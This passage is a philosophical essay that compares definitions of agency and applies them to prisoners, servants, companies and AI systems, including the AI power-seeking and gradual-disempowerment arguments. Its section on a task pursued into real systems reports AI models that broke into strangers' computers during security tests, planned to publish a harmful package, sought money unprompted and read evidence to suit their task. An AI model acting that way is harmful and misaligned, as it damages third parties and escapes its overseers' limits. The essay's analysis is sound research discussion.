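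Companies are also a problem for the premise. A company has plans, reviews its aims and adopts rules of conduct, so it might pass all three levels if having states that function as beliefs and desires is enough. Yet most people think a company matters morally only because of the people it affects. A defender of the premise must either accept that companies are moral patients or explain what an AI system would have that companies lack.

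Later evidence bears on the other two premises. Long and colleagues described AI agents such as Voyager, which set itself goals in Minecraft and kept a library of the skills it learned. They considered such systems a significant step towards robust agency but did not claim that the systems had it. In Zhou and Ackerman's competition experiment, language models did not work harder for the prizes they preferred. If a desire is a state that moves its owner to act, this result is some evidence against treating their rankings of prizes as desires. The evidence isn't conclusive, because harmful prizes did affect the models' work.

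It is also unclear which system would have the moral status. Chai and Railton use "agency" for a process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process, which helps explain why a sleeping person remains an agent. But in many AI products, a language model gets its memory and planning tools from a larger program. The combination might be a reflective agent even if the model alone isn't, and a company could break up the combination by deleting a few files.

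Long and colleagues think it very plausible that an AI system with both consciousness and robust agency would be a moral patient, and few theories of moral status imply otherwise. Robust agency without consciousness is a much weaker basis for moral status, though it may still justify inexpensive precautions, such as assessing AI systems for signs of both.

### What success in changing conditions requires

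Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call an agent robust if it keeps making good decisions when its environment changes. They prove that an agent robust to a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, a representation of what causes what and how strongly. They assume that the agent knows what has changed but can't practise in the new conditions. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and has to assess their risks immediately.

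The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a drug causes anaemia in 80% of patients, and a doctor knows this figure but an observer doesn't. The doctor must either treat a whole ward for anaemia or treat nobody, and scores a point for each patient for whom this is right. The observer describes wards where a share *q* of the patients have taken the drug and the rest definitely don't have anaemia. The share with anaemia is then 0.8*q*, so an ideal doctor treats the ward when 0.8*q* is more than 0.5, that is, when *q* is above 62.5%. From this switching point, the observer can work out that the drug causes anaemia in 0.5 / 0.625 = 80% of patients.

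An observer learns less from an imperfect doctor. If the doctor's decisions can fall short of the best possible score by up to 0.04 points per patient, the switch could come anywhere between 60% and 65%, and the observer can only narrow the figure down to between about 77% and 83%. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small shortfalls, the error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall. With enough different changes, an observer could almost always recover all the causal relations that affect the agent's success, including those between things the agent never sees.

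The theorem covers only decisions, such as diagnoses and predictions, that don't affect the environment on which success depends. It also requires the agent to cope with changes to every relevant part of its surroundings. Nadia doesn't meet this condition, because her neighbours are part of her surroundings and her policy fails when something misleads them, even though it may get her through a flood if they know what to do.

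Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents whose actions do affect the environment. These agents face new goals in the same environment, rather than new environments with the same goal. Each goal may consist of a sequence of steps, and the agent must achieve it nearly as often as the best possible agent would. An observer can then estimate *P*, the probability that an action has a certain effect, with an error of at most

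√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))),

where *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals and *δ* is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate falls short of the best possible. If *P* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.06 for goals of 101 steps and 0.03 for goals of 401 steps.

The observer again looks for a switching point. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 80% of the time. The observer lets the robot choose whether its goal for ten pushes is that the door opens at most *r* times or more than *r* times. An ideal robot chooses "more than *r*" when *r* is 7 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 8. The observer can infer that each push works between about 74% and 84% of the time, and longer series of pushes would narrow the range.

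The result doesn't hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. An agent with goals that take more steps may also not know about very rare events. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) similarly notes that a world model only needs to capture what matters for its purpose.

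Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered a fairly accurate model on average. The theorem covered only agents that see the whole environment and never randomise. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removed both restrictions. Agents that randomise still have to learn about their environment, but the model an observer can recover from their choices is less accurate.

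An agent needs more knowledge to cope with new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. A robot could achieve any goal in that room without knowing whether the lamp triggers the heater or the heater triggers the lamp. If somebody removed the lamp, though, the robot would need to know which one triggers the other.

These theorems support the sense of robustness that begins LessWrong's definition, performing well in many situations. They also support Raemon's view that people need to understand how the world works when common wisdom fails. They don't show that a robust agent must endorse its goals or understand itself, and Richens and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming that its preferences are coherent. A delivery robot could meet the conditions of both theorems while pursuing only the goals its owner gives it.

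The theorems give even less support to robust agency in the moral-status sense. At most, they suggest that a capable agent contains something like beliefs, since its choices carry accurate information about the world. Richens and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that an agent uses this information to plan, or established what it knows in any deeper sense. Intentional agency also requires desires, and both theorems take the agent's goal as given.

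## Where the definitions agree and conflict on the same cases

The delivery robot is a robust agent by one definition but not by another. The definitions also conflict on many familiar cases, and six of these show most of the disagreements.

The thermostat and the chess engine (a program that chooses moves) are ordinary ones. Ruth is a prisoner who has taught herself law to try to overturn her conviction. Colin is a contented conformist who took over his father's job, votes as his neighbours do and has never wanted to live differently. The company is a supermarket chain. The language-model agent has spent a day working alone on a computing task.

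| Case | Sociological agency | Attributed agency | Predictive sense | Robust agency (self-direction) | Robust agency (moral status) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: it has no will to act on | No: people complain to the installer | Barely: a simple rule predicts it just as well | No: it can't question its setting | No: it can't reflect or plan |
| Chess engine | No: it has a goal from its makers and can't refuse it | Hardly: players admire its moves but don't hold it to account | Yes: the goal of winning predicts its results | No: it can't examine its goal or do anything else | Unlikely: it can't reflect on what it wants |
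| Ruth, the prisoner | Limited: she has a will of her own but few options | Partly: staff punish her offences but can ignore her requests | Yes, wherever she has a choice | Yes, if she has thought her aims through | Yes: she can reflect and act on principle |
| Colin, the conformist | Yes, though other people may have shaped his will | Yes: his neighbours expect him to keep his word | Partly: habit may predict him just as well | No: he has never examined his goals | Yes: he has the capacities, even if he seldom uses them |
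| Company | Yes: it acts as a group, within the law and its market | Yes: customers can sue it | Mostly: profit predicts its prices better than its internal quarrels | Varies: it reviews its aims, but its departments may pull apart | Disputed: it plans, but few people think it matters for its own sake |
| Language-model agent | Doubtful: it can make a difference, but on a task that others set | Partly: people say that it acted, but its developer has to answer for it | Yes: the task predicts what it works towards | No: it can misjudge evidence and its own authority | Open: it plans, but it may have no desires |

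The definitions agree most closely about the thermostat. They would also agree about a free adult who had thought hard about her goals, so people can use the word "agency" for years without noticing that they mean different things by it.

Colin ranks above the chess engine on sociological agency, attributed agency and moral status, but below it on agency in the predictive sense. The goal of winning explains the engine's results, while habit may explain much of what Colin does.

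People like Colin are less likely to count as having agency under an older LessWrong wiki definition. It describes agency as the ability to do what one's beliefs indicate will achieve one's goals, so it includes the beliefs that the current entry leaves out. The older entry adds that humans seem to have little agency, because they tend to rely on ready-made answers and repeat what they did before. Whether this applies to Colin depends on why he votes as he does. If the whole street switched parties and he switched too, he would be pursuing the goal of fitting in. If he kept voting the old way, habit would be the better explanation. A sociologist might worry instead that Colin is content only because he has adapted to a life he couldn't change.

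### A task pursued into real systems

The verdicts on the language-model agent draw on real events. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Each model had to find a secret piece of information on a practice target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the internet open. It also wasn't told which systems were off limits. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours at a time.

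Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. They didn't work with other agents or try to hide what they had done. The predictive sense therefore fits them well. One model, Claude Mythos 5, planned to get into its target by publishing a harmful software package that someone there might install. It needed an email address to publish the package and concluded that it needed a phone number to get one, so it looked for money to buy a phone number. Nobody had assigned these steps, but an observer who knows the task can make sense of them all.

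The models' judgement was much worse. Anthropic describes *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions) and *recklessness* (persisting with a task even when this could cause harm). Mythos 5 kept saying that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Researchers later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. An agent that understood itself as Raemon recommends would have noticed that it was interpreting the evidence to suit the task.

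The task may not explain everything the models did. When researchers replayed parts of the incident and reminded Mythos 5 to leave other systems alone, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. If it had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped only 40% of the time. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", and it resembles the digger wasp's routine more than the pursuit of a goal.

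Another, unreleased model had lost contact with its target before it attacked other systems. In replays from that point, researchers let it end the task without penalty if it had become impossible, and the model always used this option within four turns. A model determined to find the information no matter what should have refused. Its goal may have been closer to dealing with the task it had been given. But the offer also changed the instructions, so we can't tell from the replays what the model was pursuing in the original run.

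Anthropic was assessing its own models, and has agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR. It has revised its July account, which said the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of a simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what Claude *said* it believed. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. Anyone taking the intentional stance towards these models faces the same difficulty in working out what the models believed, even though their goal was fairly clear.

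### Being predictable and being able to do otherwise

For Giddens, an agent is someone who could have acted differently. According to the LessWrong entry, the more agentic a being is, the better its goals predict its actions. These claims seem to conflict, because a person whose actions we can predict with certainty doesn't seem able to act differently.

Much of the conflict disappears once we ask what each prediction is based on. We can predict from Ruth's *social position* that she will be in her cell at midnight, since she is a prisoner and the staff lock the doors. If she slips on the stairs, we can predict from her *physical state* that she will fall. When the library trolley comes round, we can predict from her *goals* that she will take a law book. We can test whether a prediction depends on her goals by imagining that she wants something else. If Ruth had given up on her appeal, she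 might take a novel instead, but she would still be in her cell at midnight.

The locked door and the fall prevent her from doing otherwise, but our knowing that she wants a law book doesn't. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) makes the same point with an example from his own life. His friends know he dislikes alcohol, so they can predict that he will order a soft drink in a restaurant, but the choice is still up to him.

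Sociologists needn't disagree. Giddens (1984), in *Structuration Theory, Empirical Research and Social Critique*, accepts that social life is often predictable but says people largely make it so, for their own reasons. For example, trains are full at eight in the morning because thousands of passengers have decided to get to work on time.

What people do often depends on both their goals and their social position. If a town has only one large employer, we can predict that most school-leavers will work there, because they want wages and nobody else is offering any. In the predictive sense, they are agents acting sensibly on their goals, but a sociologist would say they have limited agency, because they would lose so much by refusing. The two definitions conflict here, and better predictions wouldn't resolve the conflict.

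The LessWrong entry also needs a correction, because goals often predict results better than they predict individual actions. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) imagines watching the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster. A weak player watching the game can only guess each move by looking for the best one, so he would guess the same move for either player. But he can confidently predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may not know which way the car will turn at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive. He needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the city, but not where the journey starts.

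Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom, although nobody can predict how it will bounce. One reply was that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball will go, whereas predicting Kasparov's win requires knowing that he is trying to win. This isn't quite right, since the exact odds of every move he might make in every position would also be enough. But nobody could collect all those odds, so in practice we predict his win from knowing that he wants to win.

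A better way to tell the ball from the driver is to block their paths. If someone covers the hole, the ball gets stuck, but if roadworks close the road to the airport, the driver finds another route. Another reader pointed out that a thermostat also produces a predictable temperature by switching the heating on and off at unpredictable times. This fits Dennett's view of the thermostat as a minimal agent.

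*Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) argues that a novice can't imagine everything the best chess programs might do on the board, but knows what they can't do outside the game. Observers can be less sure of the limits of language-model agents. Anthropic's testers knew what their models would be trying to find, but didn't foresee that the models would attack strangers' computers to find it. Knowing a system's goal is little help in predicting its methods when it has options the observer hasn't thought of.

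### The prisoner and the servant

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, clearly shows the difference between having a goal and having options. For a single decision, the score can't exceed the natural logarithm of the number of options. The following two examples aren't from their paper, but the figures follow from its definitions.

At night, Ruth can only stay in her cell. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so she scores 0 for any goal, whether it is getting out or staying in. In the afternoon, she can go to the library or the yard. With two options, the maximum is about 0.69 nats, and she reaches it for the goal of being in the library if she always goes there. Her aims are just as firm at night, but her behaviour then can't give any evidence of them.

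Ruth's score of zero also depends on which options the observer lists. She can't leave her cell, but she can eat her breakfast or refuse it. If the observer counts this as a decision, Ruth can score up to 0.69 for a goal such as keeping up a hunger strike. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score may change if an observer describes the decisions in finer detail. Giddens would say that someone who can still refuse food remains an agent, and hunger strikes have often forced prison authorities to respond.

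The maximum rises with the number of options, which sociologists care about, but it is a crude guide to freedom. If Ruth could choose from ten identical bowls of porridge, the maximum for breakfast would rise to 2.30 nats, but she would be no freer.

Martha is a servant. Each morning her master asks for tea or coffee, equally often, and she always brings what he asked for. The goal "he gets the drink he wants" predicts her choice perfectly, so she scores the full 0.69. For the goal "he gets tea", she scores 0, because she brings tea half the time and knowing this supposed goal wouldn't help us predict on which mornings. MacDermott and colleagues point out that observers must include the instruction in an instruction-following system's goal to fully recognise its goal-directedness.

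Martha therefore gets the highest possible score, 0.69, while acting on somebody else's will. A sociologist would ask whether she could refuse and what would happen if she did. Her score would be the same whether she would lose her job and her home or her master would simply make his own coffee. A servant who always brought the *wrong* drink would also score 0.69, like the mouse that always avoided the cheese, and she, unlike Martha, might well be acting on her own will.

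Martha may have goals besides her master's, such as paying for her sister's education. To find out, we would have to observe her when her wishes and her master's differ, for example on her day off or when another household offers her better wages. Zhou and Ackerman's competition tested language models in this way.

### Setting one's own final goals

Some people think a real agent must set its own *final goals*, the things it wants for their own sake. The chess engine would fail this test because its makers gave it the goal of winning. A language-model agent would also fail if a user gave it its task, even if it worked out every step itself.

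But most people would fail too. Ruth never decided to want freedom. If she had chosen it as a final goal for a reason, that reason would have appealed to something she already wanted, which would have been her more basic goal. If she had chosen it for no reason, the choice would have been more like tossing a coin than exercising her will. A father who could take a pill to stop caring about his children would presumably refuse it. Having no wish to change his final goals doesn't make him less of an agent. List similarly argues that free will can't require control over everything that shaped one's personality, preferences and beliefs, because then nobody would have it.

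A more reasonable requirement is that an agent can question its goals and give some of them up. Colin could do this, though he never has, and the chess engine couldn't.

It also matters who can change the goal *now*. A violinist whose parents taught her to love music is pursuing her own goal when she practises, because her parents can no longer change it. Martha's master changes her goal every morning. By this standard, language-model agents have little agency of their own, since a user can usually give them a new task in one sentence. But the user's control isn't complete. Mythos 5, for example, carried on despite a reminder it had read three turns earlier.

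An agent can also take initiative without choosing its final goals. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that AI systems don't act on their own, and that we should see them as partners of the people who start and supervise their work. List replies that a system may still be an agent while it is active, even if its agency is dormant while it waits for a prompt, like a hibernating animal's. He imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds flexibly to threats nobody has defined for it. Its commanders gave it the task, but they would be unwise to treat it as a tool that does only what they had in mind.

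### List's conditions for free will

List's account of free will might reconcile the predictive sense with the sociological one, because it combines acting on goals with being able to do otherwise. He holds that a person, animal or machine has free will if it meets three conditions:

- *Intentional agency* means much the same as in the work on AI welfare: pursuing goals through beliefs and desires.
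- *Alternative possibilities* means having more than one course of action to choose from.
- *Causal control* means that the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions make the difference to what it does.

List decides whether a system meets the conditions for agency by asking whether we have good reasons to explain its behaviour in those terms. He takes this approach from Dennett, but treats a successful explanation as evidence that the system is an agent, not as what makes it one.

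Dennett sometimes argued that free choice doesn't require alternatives. His example was Martin Luther, who allegedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when the church told him to renounce his criticisms of it. List thinks Luther could have renounced them, but only by abandoning values he wasn't willing to give up. This fits the earlier point about prediction, since anyone who knew Luther well could have foreseen his answer.

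A computer program seems a harder case, because its exact internal state may fix its next step. List replies that many internal states can correspond to the same beliefs and goals, so more than one next step may be possible if we describe the system only by its beliefs and goals. He thinks this is the right level of description for questions about choice. A sceptic could object that leaving out the details makes us ignorant of what the system will do, but doesn't make the system able to do something else. List's best answer is that economists, historians and judges describe people at the same level, and would have to give up most of their explanations if choices at that level weren't real.

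Causal control is the easiest condition to test. List's example is raising his arm to vote. His intention to vote "yes" makes the difference if he wouldn't have raised his arm without it, and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. Researchers can check this in a language model by replaying its work from any point, whereas a committee meeting can't be rerun.

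Anthropic's replays come close to such a test. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It kept engaging with the company's systems in about 69% of replays. When researchers added further evidence that the company was real, the figure barely changed, to 67%. When they added a notice that access wasn't permitted, it fell to 23%, and a more forceful note in the instructions reduced it to zero. The model's beliefs about permission seem to have affected its actions.

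When Mythos 5 was given evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% at one point, but it carried on about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live stopped it from publishing the package as planned. Either the model's belief had little effect on its actions, or what it said was a poor guide to what it believed. A system can therefore meet the third condition for some of its beliefs but not others.

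List denies that thermostats and chess computers have free will, because we can explain them just as well without mentioning choice. A chess computer, for example, follows a rule that turns each position into the next. His argument seems right for the thermostat but doubtful for the chess computer. To apply the rule, we would usually need to know how the program evaluates positions, so we would still be referring to its goal. List mentions this objection in a footnote. He also says that a system could have free will if it were too complex to explain in practice without mentioning choice, and the strongest modern chess engines may be complex enough.

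Colin meets all three conditions. Ruth does too, though she has fewer options, and List accepts that the scope for choice comes in degrees. He also thinks companies can qualify if they are organised in the right way, since economists routinely explain what companies do as choosing between options to make a profit.

This partly reconciles the LessWrong entry with Giddens, because an agent can act predictably on its goals and still have been able to act otherwise. But List keeps free will separate from moral responsibility, which he thinks also requires the capacity for moral thought. Great apes could have free will without being answerable for what they do, so we can't use his conditions to determine who has attributed agency. They also don't require an agent to have examined its goals, whereas robust agency in the self-direction sense does.

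They also don't specify whose will a person is acting on, or what she would lose by refusing. Martha has beliefs and desires, could refuse to bring the coffee, and brings it because she intends to. Another servant might also meet the conditions but have savings and three other job offers, while Martha has nowhere else to go. List would say that both have free will, but a sociologist would say that the other servant has far more agency.

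## Checking arguments that use the word "agency"

List and the sociologist can both be right about Martha, because they are answering different questions. Trouble starts when somebody uses both answers in one argument. Suppose her master reasons as follows:

1. Martha has agency.
2. People with agency leave jobs that treat them badly.
3. Martha has stayed, so her job doesn't treat her badly.

Both premises sound reasonable, but "agency" changes its meaning between them, a mistake called *equivocation*. Four steps help to find it.

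One way to check the argument is to replace "agency" with each definition in turn. In the predictive sense, the first premise means that Martha's goals predict what she does, which is true. The second means that anyone whose goals predict their behaviour will leave a bad job, which is false because a person with nowhere else to live has a good reason to stay. In the sociological sense, the second premise is roughly true of people with savings and other offers, but the first is mostly false because Martha has neither.

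*What would remove the agency?* Martha would lose agency in the predictive sense if she started acting from blind habit, and in the sociological sense if every other household stopped hiring. This question is often the quickest to use, because people who can't define agency can usually say what would take it away.

*One check is to identify whose goals the argument is about.* You can predict which drink a servant brings from her master's wishes, but whether she would leave depends partly on her own.

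One check is whether a single reading of "agency" makes every premise true, and in this argument none does. Martha's master could repair the argument by replacing the first premise with one he can check, such as that another household has offered her a better job.

An argument that fails this check may still have a true conclusion. Martha's job, for example, may be pleasant. An argument can also legitimately use a word in two senses if someone defends a premise that connects them. Anyone who infers from a system's agency that it has moral status, or that it is to blame for harm, needs such a premise.

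### The argument that capable AI will seek power

A common argument, in short, is that highly capable AI systems will be agents, agents tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and so highly capable AI systems will tend to seek power. The table shows this argument under several readings of "agent".

| Reading of "agent" | Will capable AI systems be agents? | Do such agents tend to seek power? |
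|---|---|---|
| Acts on its own will (sociological) | Doubtful while developers and users set most of its goals | Not in general: many free people don't want power |
| Others treat it as answerable (attributed) | Depends on what people decide | No: this status doesn't determine what it wants |
| Its goals predict its behaviour (predictive) | Likely: tasks already predict much of what AI agents do | Not in general: a satnav doesn't |
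| Has goals it endorses on reflection (self-direction) | Unclear | Depends on the goals |
| Has capacities that might ground moral status | Unclear | Depends on its desires |
| Makes long-term plans for large aims and understands power | An open question | More plausible |

*Agency from a causal perspective* makes a similar point about the predictive sense, noting that satnavs and content recommenders are somewhat goal-directed but show no drive to preserve themselves.

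The last reading combines Ngo's traits with a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using models of the world, and understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith argues that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building ones that merely look attractive to use. Some may then seek power on a scale that permanently disempowers humanity. Carlsmith defines "agentic planning" and lists the other features separately, so this version doesn't obviously equivocate. But he also warns that being unclear about such abstractions is one of the most likely ways for the argument to mislead.

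On this reading, the first premise is a forecast about what people will build. Eric Drexler has argued that advanced AI could instead consist of many services that each do a narrow job. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a language model trained only to model human text isn't goal-directed, but that later training usually makes it goal-directed. If that is right, developers could leave out the goals and keep much of the capability. But customers want systems that finish long tasks alone, and companies already sell them, so capable AI systems will probably pursue the tasks people give them. This demand is weaker evidence that they will have goals that extend decades ahead.

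The second premise also combines two claims that the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has separated. One is that power would be *useful* for most goals, and the other is that very intelligent agents will *pursue* it. Becoming mayor would help a gardener get more allotments, but campaigning would take her whole summer, so she doesn't run. An AI system with a modest task might likewise gain too little from power to pursue it. But Mythos 5's search for money shows that an AI can seek resources without anyone telling it to, though seeking lasting control over people would go much further.

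### Whether predictions will hold in new situations

Suppose a supermarket's AI system has ordered stock for two years, and the manager has predicted its orders well by assuming that its goal is to keep the shelves full. The manager now plans to switch it off. A colleague predicts that it will resist, because the shelves would soon be empty without it. But a system that reorders whatever sold last week might have placed the same orders, and it wouldn't resist. The successful predictions don't show which kind of system the supermarket has.

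Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in a 2021 comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah had described a common argument that very intelligent systems will make long-term plans, and will work against us if their goals are even slightly wrong. But if "agent" means only that the intentional stance reliably predicts a system's behaviour, calling the system an agent doesn't explain why it would do something new and catastrophic. The stance has worked in situations people have observed, none of which involved human extinction. Shah thought anyone who accepts this definition should conclude that AI risk isn't really about agency.

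The essay's author replied that "agent" could keep its meaning, and that extra assumptions about how a system works and was trained would explain why the intentional stance should keep working in unfamiliar situations. Shah agreed. The definition can therefore describe what people fear, but the reason to expect it has to come from assumptions like these.

*Grokking the Intentional Stance* recommends that we stop debating whether AI systems "are agents" and ask how far it makes sense to treat them as agents, given what we know. This advice needs qualifying, because the answer can depend on what we are forecasting. It may make good sense to treat the stock system as an agent when forecasting next week's order, but much less sense when forecasting how it will react to the manager.

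Another reply is that we often make successful predictions about new situations. We expect a friend to head for the exit in a fire even if we have never seen her in one, because we know how other people behave in fires and she resembles them in most relevant ways. But we have far less experience with AI systems, and a new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

Shah suggested three kinds of further evidence: details of how a system works, trends in observed behaviour, and the kinds of solution that training tends to find. The supermarket could look for all three:

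- Researchers could check whether the system represents its own shutdown as something that affects the shelves, and whether changing that representation changes what it does.
- They could test it in simulations that come gradually closer to the feared case, such as losing a supplier, then part of its budget, then its permission to place orders. If the goal predicts 95% of its choices in the first case, 70% in the second and 30% in the third, nobody should rely on that goal to predict what happens at shutdown.
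- They could find out whether its training rewarded full shelves over many months or only the accuracy of each day's order. Training on single days would give it less reason to care about being there tomorrow.

The break-ins by Anthropic's models provide a little evidence of the second kind. The models were in a situation their testers hadn't planned, and the assigned task explained much, but not all, of what they did.

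In an online discussion of academic fields and AI safety, one participant complained that pitches for AI safety "oscillate" between two ideas of agency. On the thin idea, an agent can represent the world, make plans and carry them out. On the more substantive one, an agent can act on a wide variety of things, including other agents, and adjust flexibly as it does so. A chess engine nearly meets the thin definition, but nobody fears that it will take over a country. An advocate makes the same mistake as Martha's master if they use the thin idea to show that agents already exist and the substantive one to show that agents are dangerous.

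The participant gave no examples, so we can't tell how common the mistake is. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning is close to the thin idea, but his argument doesn't rely on it alone. The participant also doubted that "agency" is a useful word when talking to philosophers, because it brings in matters irrelevant to AI safety. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium of the Canadian AI consortium IVADO, Facal (2026) describes a similar tension: AI researchers often call systems agents without assuming that they have subjective experience or robust moral responsibility.

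### The claim that AI gains agency as humans lose it

Some writers describe agency as passing from people to machines. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, include a graph in which AI systems gain "power or agency over the world" while human agency falls. They argue that this could happen even if AI systems do what people intend and never seek power, because the systems can change what people intend.

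They define human agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being. A person needs several valuable goals to choose from and the ability to achieve the one she chooses. This is close to sociological agency, and they note its similarity to Sen's work. They calculate a person's agency by adding up the values of her available goals:

*F* = *f*(*g*₁) + *f*(*g*₂) + … + *f*(*g*ₙ),

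where *f*(*g*) reflects both how much a goal would contribute to her well-being and how able she is to achieve it.

Suppose Ines could become a nurse, a teacher or a shopkeeper. Each goal has a value of 5, so her agency is their sum, 15. An AI adviser proposes a plan that raises the value of nursing to 16 but makes the other two careers impossible. Her total would rise to 16, although she would have only one option left. Mitelut and colleagues want to avoid this, so they multiply the new value of any goal that has become less valuable by a penalty factor. But if an impossible goal has a value of zero, multiplying it by the penalty still gives zero, and the total remains 16. Subtracting the lost value would work better, as it gives 16 − 10 = 6.

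Their simulations show how options could disappear. A simulated person repeatedly chose among four actions with the same average reward. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each action, the person kept using all four over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added an AI adviser that recommended whichever action seemed most valuable and slightly raised its value to the person. Each increase was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person came to choose one action almost every time. A firm limit on how far the adviser could shift the values preserved more options.

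The simulation illustrates a possible mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how strongly real advisers influence people, because the researchers chose the size of the nudge and made it persistent. Real people also get bored, argue with friends and ignore advice.

It also shows why the claim about AI gaining agency is ambiguous, and neither sense of the word makes both halves of the claim true. In the predictive sense, the adviser doesn't gain agency, because it follows the same rule throughout. The person, if anything, does, because her preferences now strongly favour one action and predict her choices better. In the sociological sense, the person loses agency, but the adviser doesn't gain any, because it has no will of its own to act on.

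The claim is more plausible if "agency" means influence over what happens. The adviser gains influence over the person's choices, and she loses influence over her own life. But AI can gain influence without people losing it. If a blind man's phone reads street signs aloud, the software influences where he goes and also gives him more places to go. The claim therefore needs a further premise about when AI replaces people's choices instead of helping to carry them out. Asking people whether they feel in control wouldn't settle this because, as Mitelut and colleagues point out, people can still feel in control after they have lost it.

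Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, offer a version that doesn't need AI to have agency at all. They call humans disempowered when they can't meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. Their argument, in brief, is:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people steer them through votes and purchases, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
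2. AI could replace much of that work and thought, so the systems would have less need to serve people.
3. Where the systems already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
4. Failures in one system can worsen the others, for example when companies use their wealth to influence laws.
5. People could therefore lose most of their influence, perhaps permanently.

Kulveit and colleagues say this could happen without any deliberate or agentic action by AI, because people and institutions would be following their own incentives. Most of the argument still works if we replace "AI" with "very good automatic machinery", so the word "agency" causes no equivocation here. The premises may be false, however.

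The second premise is the most important. Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and so can more easily ignore them. Norway shows that the effect isn't inevitable, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind and points out that they assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, people would keep much of the influence that comes from being needed.

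Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative disempowerment, where people might be richer than today but direct a shrinking share of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, where they might struggle to afford food or energy. Showing that people will be disempowered in the relative sense isn't enough to show that they will be in the absolute sense.

It still helps to ask whose goals the machines would serve. If they served a few owners, those owners would gain power over everyone else, and wider ownership might help. If every machine did what its user asked but competition pushed the economy away from what people want, changing the owners might make little difference. Kulveit and colleagues focus on the second danger. They suggest two measures that don't require deciding whether the systems are agents: AI's share of the economy, measured separately from the shares of labour and capital,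 and the number of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

### Repairing the word

One way to prevent such confusion is to replace "agency" with a profile of separate capacities, as Chai and Railton do with their seven. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) lists them as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality (acting for reasons). Dung suggests, more speculatively, that such profiles may help explain when AI systems would seek power. An advocate of the power-seeking argument would then have to say which dimensions matter. Planning and efficacy presumably do, but intentionality may not, since a system could act for excellent reasons without ever seeking power.

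The main drawback of profiles is that they don't rank systems. Suppose system A scores 8 out of 10 for planning and 2 for autonomy, while system B scores 3 and 9. If planning counts for 70% and autonomy for 30%, A scores higher overall, with 6.2 to B's 4.8. With the weights reversed, B scores higher, with 7.2 to A's 3.8. A regulator who wants stricter rules for "more agentic" systems must choose the weights or set a separate limit for each capacity. Researchers also disagree about what to include in a profile. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) uses three dimensions: how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. Chai and Railton reply in part that the capacities they chose belong together, because a system that has all of them can pursue a goal over time as circumstances change.

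A second repair splits agency into parts that different systems can supply. In one proposal, the four parts are goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation and the ability to plan. A company that hires management consultants supplies the goal and acts on the plan, while the consultants study the situation and write the plan. An AI system could similarly plan a delivery route without wanting anything delivered. Splitting agency this way shows that the power-seeking argument assumes a capable AI will have all four parts in one system.

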